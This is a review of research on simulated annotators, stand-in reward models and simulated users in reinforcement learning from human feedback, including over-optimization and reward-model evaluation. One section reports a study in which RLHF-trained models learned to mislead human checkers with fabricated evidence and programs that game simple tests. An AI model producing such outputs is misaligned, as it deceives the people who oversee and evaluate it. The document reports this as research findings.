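For *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 studies of robots that learn from the people around them. They list ten of these as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger, and note that even the larger ones did not recruit the robots' intended users. Only one of the 20 measured whether participants felt safe. The review excluded studies with purely simulated feedback, so it can't show how common those are.

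Coroiu and colleagues then tested whether people give feedback without being asked, something that simulated teachers usually leave out. Participants sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth. They could give a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt. Another 23 could open it whenever they liked.

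People who had to wait for the system to ask gave more ratings than people who volunteered them, an average of 9.2 compared with 5.2. More of their ratings were also positive (93% compared with 78%), so they gave roughly 0.6 negative ratings each, while people who volunteered ratings gave roughly 1.2. Volunteered ratings were much more strongly related to how safe people said they had felt. The estimated difference in the strength of this relationship was 1.0 (95% interval 0.13 to 1.9), so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Mental workload did not clearly differ between the two conditions.

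A standard simulated teacher could not show this effect, because it gives the same answer whether or not it is asked. An experimenter could program it to give feedback only when the robot came too close, but the result would follow from that assumption.

The design may have enlarged the difference. The question came just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people may have felt generous. The robot also stopped automatically before any collision, so its distance was always literally "sufficient". Its movements followed a fixed program, and nobody trained a policy on the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that volunteered feedback produces a safer robot. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four people who gave no feedback. A robot that relied on volunteered ratings would have no data from people like them, whether they were content or didn't bother to complain.

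## Simulated annotators and stand-in rewards for language models

Testing a language model needs no physical machine, so the main extra expense is the people who give feedback. Researchers replace these people in two ways. Some use a simulated annotator, which is a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Others use a large reward model already fitted to human labels and treat its scores as the truth. Most of the experiments below date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so their figures for how well a model labels text are out of date. Researchers still use the same experimental designs.

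### Thirteen simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for comparing training methods without paying for human labels. They fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA 7B, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This starting model then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, an annotator picked the better one, and these choices served as training data for each method.

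The simulator has a pool of 13 annotators, made by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models: GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003. One prompt tells GPT-4 to prefer long answers and another tells it to prefer short ones. The simulator shuffles the order of the two answers because the annotators tend to pick whichever comes first. During training it also reverses a quarter of the labels at random. A thousand training labels cost 6 dollars from the simulator and 300 dollars from crowdworkers.

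Without the reversals, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66%. These crowdworkers' judgments were probably more uniform than those of ordinary users. The researchers chose 16 of 34 applicants for their agreement with the researchers' own answers, and later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

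The main test ran the whole process twice, once with simulated annotators and once with people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which judges preferred each method's answers to Davinci003's. The figures from the run with people have standard errors of about 1.7 points.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which trains the policy on a reward model | 46.8 | 55.1 |
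| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by a reward model | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration, which fine-tunes on such best answers | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, no comparisons | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model, no comparisons | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |

Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. That figure includes four models they did not train, from raw LLaMA to GPT-4, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. For the six methods in the table, the correlation is 0.94. The only pair in the wrong order is 3.6 points apart in the human evaluation, so the MMRV is 1.2 points.

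Two of the six methods don't use comparisons. The other four came out in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The robot and video-game studies offer weaker evidence that rankings stay the same when the teacher changes, but this result rests on only four methods and one starting model. DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, tied with PPO in simulation, but people never judged it.

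The simulator was less reliable for estimating how much each method helps. PPO gained 10.1 points over the starting model with simulated annotators and 10.8 with people, but expert iteration gained 5.2 points with simulated annotators and only 1.4 with people. Fine-tuning on preferred answers made no difference in simulation but lowered the score by 6.4 points with people. The best training settings also differed. The researchers set PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times higher with human labels than with simulated ones.

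### Why the labels needed noise

Researchers call it over-optimization when a policy exploits a reward model's errors, as in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with frozen reward models. Dubois and colleagues found that with human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the methods optimized the reward harder. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates never fell, and taking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human labels.

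The simulator showed over-optimization only after Dubois and colleagues reversed some of the labels. They tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced a decline. Using 13 simulated annotators without reversals was not enough. Because the researchers adjusted the simulator until over-optimization appeared, the simulator didn't predict it.

At the rate they needed, the simulated annotators also disagreed with one another more than people did. A single simulated label differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels. If human labels lead to a decline despite less disagreement, random error is probably only part of the cause, and mistakes that people repeat may be another.

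However, in the 2022 stand-in reward experiments described below, another team saw clear over-optimization even though the labels contained no random errors. Their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while AlpacaFarm's had 7 billion, which may be why AlpacaFarm's were less prone to over-optimization with clean labels.

The noisy labels that made the simulator realistic worked poorly for training a model to release. When people judged the results, PPO trained on these labels won 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%. PPO trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%. A developer might therefore want to use noisy simulated labels to choose a method and cleaner ones to train the final model.

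### AI labels in place of human ones

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI labels could replace human labels in training, changing only the source of the labels. A large Google model, PaLM 2 L, labelled pairs of answers, and the policy was a much smaller version of the same model. People then judged the policies on three tasks. The baseline is the policy before reinforcement learning.

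| Human judgement | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When judges compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Length accounted for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries, but it helped both policies about equally.

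These results look better than AlpacaFarm's, where labels from GPT-4 led to a win rate five points lower than human labels did. But the two studies disagree less than they appear to, because each AlpacaFarm win rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, which makes the gap only about two standard errors of the difference. Lee, Phatale and colleagues also gave their annotator narrower tasks, showed it each pair in both orders, and averaged the answers. Even so, PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest version of PaLM 2 did so on 56%.

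The AI annotator matched human labels on 78% of the summary pairs on which the human labeller had been highly confident. The paper compares this with a rate of 73% to 77% for agreement between people, but the comparison favours the annotator because those pairs are presumably easier. The researchers also used a language model to help choose which version of each policy to show the human judges, which could have favoured the policy trained on AI labels.

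AI labels have since become routine. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback grew from a cheap source of comparisons into general-purpose model judges, and then into rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online edition, adds that many new projects skip human labels altogether. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. The chapter also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a current model.

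For tasks such as mathematics, developers can avoid the question by rewarding answers that a program can check. For other tasks, the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares the textbook's title, treats an AI label as a possibly biased estimate of a human one. It describes recent work that combines many AI labels with a small number of careful human ones. In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues tried simply mixing the two and found no benefit over human labels alone.

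### A reward model that plays the person

Measuring over-optimization precisely takes far more human labels than most researchers can afford, because people have to judge the policy again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This "gold" model came from Ouyang and colleagues, who had trained it on human labels.

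The experiment worked as follows.

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
3. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.
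5. The gold model scored the results.

They measured how far optimization had moved the policy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, which here is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy's answers have become. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

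The coefficient α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down. Each method and each proxy has its own values. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

$$d_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}; \qquad\qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R = \beta\, d_{\text{RL}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The peak is then at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

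| Answers sampled | Divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen answers provide 79% of the best possible gain, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 makes the result slightly worse. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reward peaks at 1.8 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. At twice the peak distance, reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its peak gain, while best-of-n sampling loses all of it, whatever the coefficients.

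Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they then ran the experiment with 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they tolerated more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher score, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

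The formula also suggests why fresh labels help. If a developer covers the same distance in k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each one, the final reward rises by βd ln k. In the example, two stages instead of one would raise it from 1.8 to 3.0. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

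*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results, finding that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of labels but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

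### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is always consistent, like an error-free simulated teacher. A human labeller may prefer an answer that only appears to meet the request, and Gao and colleagues identify this gap between labels and real intentions as the main limitation of their study. The gap doesn't exist in their set-up because the gold score is the truth by definition. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that learns to do the same still counts as accurate.

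The gold model and its proxies also share a GPT-3 design, so they may make similar mistakes, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they would with people. The gold model is also a fitted reward model, so its scores may become inaccurate when a policy has moved far from the text that people labelled. So although the curves are good evidence that over-optimization follows a regular pattern, developers can't use them to work out how far a policy can move before human users start to notice a decline.

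Human approval can also rise while the answers get no better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary methods, then paid 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes per program.

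For the questions, the study used two reward models fitted to human judgements. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and the other on people's evaluations of arguments on this task. There were too few human judgements of programs, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest available tests. The false-positive rate is how often people accepted a wrong output.

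| Reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When the model had task-specific training, people judged its answers less accurately than chance. The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence, more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and tangled programs that passed the checkers' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the training procedure itself worked.

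Three minutes is very little time to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and people with more time would presumably catch more errors, but commercial labellers and ordinary users are often in a hurry too. The checkers were not told which model had produced an answer, and they spent at least as long on the trained model's output.

The programming reward is also an unusually good simulated teacher. Wen and colleagues designed it after watching how people check programs, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's ratings (0.63). True correctness correlated with people's ratings at only 0.49. Because the reward reproduced a shortcut that people take, training on it produced programs that real people wrongly accepted, a problem that an error-free simulated teacher would not have revealed.

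### How an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy, or how often it ranks a pair of answers the same way as a held-out label. But training pushes the policy toward the answers the reward model scores highest, and the test may include few answers like those.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) cites Fluri and colleagues' *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) among the theoretical works that are pessimistic about optimizing an imperfect reward. The central argument about low error and high regret needs only one prompt. Regret here is the true reward of the best answer minus that of the answer the policy ends up giving.

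Suppose the starting model gives a terrible answer once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores that answer above all others but ranks the rest perfectly. A random test pair contains the terrible answer only about 0.2% of the time, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But a policy that fully maximizes the learned reward gives the terrible answer every time and has the maximum possible regret. The same is true if the starting model gives the terrible answer once in a million attempts, so no accuracy below 100% can guarantee a good policy on its own.

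A guarantee is possible if the test data cover everything. Let p be the lowest probability that the test data give to any answer, and E the average size of the reward model's error on those data. Call the truly best answer y* and the answer with the highest learned reward ŷ. Since the reward model ranks ŷ at least as high as y*, its errors on the two answers must together be at least as large as the regret. Each of those errors contributes at least p times its size to the average, so

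$$\text{regret} \le \frac{E}{p}$$

This bound is almost useless for text. If an answer had just 20 words, with two choices for each, there would be about a million possible answers, so p could be at most one in a million. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0000001.

Keeping the policy close to the starting model helps only if the limit is tight. If the starting model gives the terrible answer once in a thousand samples, best-of-16 sampling would select it 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 sampling 63% of the time. A policy that always gave it would have a divergence from the starting model of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, well within the range that Gao and colleagues explored. This example is a worst case and doesn't show how often real reward models have such blind spots. Measuring that requires experiments in which people judge the trained policies.

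### Reward-model scores against trained policies

Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared reward models trained on AI labels with reward models trained on human labels. The AI-trained models were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate on held-out human labels, yet the resulting policies were as good or better. Part of that accuracy gap was expected, because the human-trained models had learned from the same labellers who supplied the test labels. But even between two reward models trained on AI labels, the one with 77.9% accuracy led to a worse policy than the one with 74.2%.

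Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using each of nine reward models to train the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 blind votes over six days, including votes on some models without this training. The table compares each reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, averaged over five benchmarks, with the score of the model it was used to train.

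| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| None (original model) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models failed to improve the model, though all four scored high on the leading benchmark of the time, and the largest came last. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.60, or about 0.33 without Athene-70B.

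Frick and colleagues found that the best predictor of the final scores was accuracy on pairs that people had judged on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, which fits the idea that a policy exploits the reward model's weak spots. Accuracy on human labels can therefore be informative, despite the worst case above.

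Several things suggest the correlation would be lower elsewhere. With nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before highlighting the best. The test pairs and the final votes came from the same website, so both reflect its visitors' tastes. DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of answers written by the original model, so the policy never searched for new ways to raise the reward. Frick and colleagues warn that other algorithms, such as PPO, may need different qualities in a reward model. And visitors' votes measure approval, which Wen and colleagues showed can rise without any gain in correctness.

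RewardBench, the leading benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the final scores. Frick and colleagues chose reward models that were already near the top, and small differences in score there are mostly noise or specialization. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that a better RewardBench score harms a policy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for the original RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must find the one acceptable answer among four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original. The sixth domain tests whether the model treats equally good answers alike. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test model judges, but drops the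 sixth domain and sets aside 500 prompts for development, so its averages aren't comparable with the 2025 ones.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, but they describe the scores only as a helpful signal for PPO. This makes sense because best-of-n sampling chooses among answers the starting model already gives, much as the benchmark does, while PPO moves the policy towards answers the benchmark doesn't contain.

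They also found that a high-scoring reward model could train a poor policy if the two came from different model families, so not every developer can find the best reward model from a leaderboard. Mismatched pairs can still do well. InternLM2-7B, for example, came third in Frick and colleagues' experiment with a Llama policy. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A developer can use accuracy to discard weak candidates, then train a policy with each of the remaining few and have people compare the results.

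## Simulated users of conversational assistants

Unlike a simulated annotator, which only judges finished answers, a simulated user takes part in a conversation, where each message affects what the assistant does next. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test with simulated users, has 115 retail tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. Each task has four steps.

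1. A language model receives written instructions about the customer it should play, including what the customer wants and any conditions.
2. It writes to the assistant, which can't see these instructions. The assistant asks questions, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's rules.
3. The conversation continues until the simulated customer ends it.
4. A program checks that the final database matches the expected one and that the assistant gave any required information. The assistant either passes or fails.

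The simulator produces the customer's messages, and in many tests it also rates the conversation afterwards. A model can be good at one of these roles and bad at the other.

### Replacing the simulated customer with people

At Carnegie Mellon University, Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested both roles in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The same assistant, GPT-5.2, served these people and 31 simulators. The people and simulators also answered a survey about how successful, efficient and human the assistant seemed.

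The researchers summarize how closely a simulator resembles people in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four scores cover behaviour, and each of these averages several counts, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If M is the simulator's figure and H the human one, the score for a count is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so GPT-4o scores 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth score covers outcomes. The researchers group the tasks by difficulty and calculate a calibration error,

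$$E = \sum_b w_b\,|S_b - H_b|$$

where S_b and H_b are the assistant's success rates with simulated and human customers in group b, and w_b is the group's share of the tasks. The score is 100 × (1 − E). The sixth score is 100 minus the average gap between simulated and human survey answers, as a percentage of the scale.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another had 92.7.

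| Customer | Style | Information given | Questions and doubt | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

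Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, but its outcome score was the same as when groups of people were compared with one another. A high index therefore doesn't reliably show that a simulator gives accurate success rates.

Most simulators were too cooperative. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for details with only a name and a postcode and took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three. Simulators also used less accusatory language than people. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

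The simulators also gave inflated ratings. For the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter about whether the assistant had completed the task.

People also often disagreed with the automatic pass mark. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the pass mark misses much of what users care about. That is probably true, but customers can't see the database, so some may have believed an order was correct when it wasn't.

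More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Index scores tended to rise with capability among OpenAI's models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the small Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, partly because it then expressed doubt about twice as often as people did.

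Because only one assistant served the human customers, the study can't show whether simulators would rank several assistants correctly. A simulator may rank systems well without sounding human. In conversational search, *AutoSim* (2026) compares a language model's judgements of search results with official human judgements. Both sets of judgements put search systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of up to 0.91, although the model's messages average 37.5 words and real users' messages average 12.8.

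### Results that depend on who the customer is

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant and four different simulators as the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulator to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two papers test their assistants with different simulators, a difference of up to 9 points between their results could come entirely from the simulators.

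The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table covers ages 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries. The calibration error, in percentage points, compares each group with GPT-4o as the simulated customer.

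| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Among Americans of all ages, the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences in success between countries were not significant.

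Chance produces some calibration error in groups this small. About 40 people made roughly 160 attempts, or about 27 at each of six difficulty levels. If the true success rate were 50%, even a perfect simulator would show an average error of nearly 8 points, so the difference between errors of 13.0 and 15.6 means little. The difference for Americans of all ages, 11.7 versus 20.3, comes from larger groups and is more convincing.

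Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. In the conversations with people, the assistant alone was to blame for 24.5% of the failures and the customer alone for 62.2%. With the simulator, the figures were 48.9% and 40.0%. An engineer who read only the simulated failures might therefore work on the assistant's actions, even though failures with people more often happened because the customer misunderstood or left out something.

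Some of those customer errors may come from the experiment itself. Participants in both studies were playing a role, and one who forgot part of a long instruction could cause a failure. Real customers know what they want, but they may be less patient than someone paid to finish. The human success rates are better evidence than the simulated ones, but they don't show exactly how the assistant would perform in a real shop.

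### Do the two studies conflict?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers mostly inflate success rates. Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated customers are too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones. The two findings are compatible because of how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty.

GPT-4o played both customer and assistant in five runs of each task. The 18 tasks chosen for the study include three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so their simulated success rate is 50.0% by design. With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the simulator overstated the overall rate here too, by about 5 points.

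On the hardest tasks, the assistant's success rate with simulated users was 0%, so its rate with people could not be lower. It was 30.8%. Some of this gap may be luck, since a task that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, where the rate with people was only 39.0%. GPT-4o's simulated average over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so more simulated runs would be more likely to raise that 60% than to lower it.

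The published averages also show roughly how the simulator compared with people at the other five levels. If people made equal numbers of attempts at each of the six levels, their success rates add up to 6 × 45.2 ≈ 271 points, compared with 300 for the simulator, a net overestimate of 29. The calibration error for American participants was 15.1, so the six gaps add up to about 91 points when their direction is ignored. Both totals fit an underestimate of 31 points on the hardest tasks and overestimates totalling 60 elsewhere. They allow almost no underestimate at any other level, so at each level where overestimation was possible, the simulator either overestimated success or came very close to the human rate.

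The inflation also varied by dialect. The simulated 50.0% was almost exactly right for Standard American English speakers but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The size of the inflation can't be compared directly with the Carnegie Mellon result, because the two studies used different assistants, tasks and simulators.

### Training that worked with real people

Simulated users can also help train an assistant, which may then learn to exploit their unrealistic habits. In two studies, assistants trained this way still did well with real people.

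In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to work with users over several turns. They had GPT-4o-mini play the user for a few turns after a candidate reply, then rewarded the reply based on the resulting conversation. The reward combined the quality of the finished work, measured against a known target, with a penalty for length and a language model's rating of the interaction. In simulated document editing, the interactivity score rose from 46 to 92.

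The researchers then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original model, or the original model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The simulation predicted the main result correctly but was less reliable for the prompted model. Simulated conversations with the prompted model used about 12% fewer tokens than those with the original, but the published time savings imply that people spent about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the original. One participant complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions.

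In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan and has to infer it from what the person builds. It earns 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each incorrect one. The researchers needed a simulated builder to train it with, so they compared eight candidates with recordings of five people in 18 building sessions and with how fast people build. The table shows the share of the house that people and three of the candidates had finished when working alone.

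| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning (PPO) | 96% | 100% |
| Trained to imitate the recordings | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 44% | 91% |
| People | 42% | 95% |

The researchers chose the builder that combined imitation with planning. With the trained assistant's help, it needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved it only 4 actions.

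Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order and without being told who or what was helping. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the trained assistant at 3.1, the imitation assistant at 1.7 and a human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the trained assistant than alone. The simulation therefore ranked the two assistants correctly, although the large gap between them made this fairly easy.

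### Why some simulated training transfers

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the simulator by training copies of one small assistant with the same reward but different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The table shows language-model judges' scores out of 100. The new simulator was fine-tuned on more recent messages, and neither assistant had trained with it.

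| Assistant | With the role-playing simulator | With the new simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The researchers then followed Wu and colleagues' procedure with 283 people, who compared two assistants side by side on writing tasks. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. For the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, the figure was 58.1%. The new simulator ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it also showed a 12-point gain from role-play training that didn't appear in people's preferences.

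The simulators that worked for Laidlaw and colleagues and for Suh and colleagues were built with data from real people. *CollabLLM* succeeded with a role-playing model much like the one that failed for Suh and colleagues. Its reward may explain the difference. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' reward, it compared the work with a known target, so an assistant couldn't score well just by pleasing the simulated user. Suh and colleagues' reward came entirely from language-model judges. *CollabLLM* also started from a larger model than Suh and colleagues did, and these studies can't separate the two explanations.

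Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't make a simulator suitable for every task. UserLM-8B, which was trained this way, had an index of only 62.0 on τ-bench and sometimes responded as if it were the customer-service agent.

### What to check before trusting a result

The first step is to repeat the test with a different simulator, preferably one fitted to real users' messages. If the assistant's lead disappears, it depended on behavior specific to the first simulator. If the lead remains, it could still be larger than it would be with real users, as Suh and colleagues' 12-point gain was.

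The next step is to compare the simulator with recorded conversations from the intended product. Message length and the amount of information in the first two messages are easy to measure, but they don't show whether the simulator's success rates are right. Checking those rates requires a separate comparison at each level of difficulty, with the levels defined independently of the simulator's results.

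A quality score used to support a simulator should fall when the simulator is deliberately made worse. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as accepting broken work or dropping requirements. Three earlier sets of measures each caught only five or six, and their combined scores were higher for users told to accept broken work. None of the three caught users told to favour one assistant, a fault that can directly change a ranking. The researchers' own measures caught all ten, but they designed those measures after seeing where the others failed.

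How much a simulated result shows also depends on who or what decided that the assistant had succeeded. A simulated user's satisfaction is weak evidence, and even when success is scored automatically, someone needs to read a sample of the passes and failures. It also matters which people the simulator was compared with, because it can closely match one group's success rate and still be off by 11 points for another.

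## What happened when assistants trained on human feedback were released

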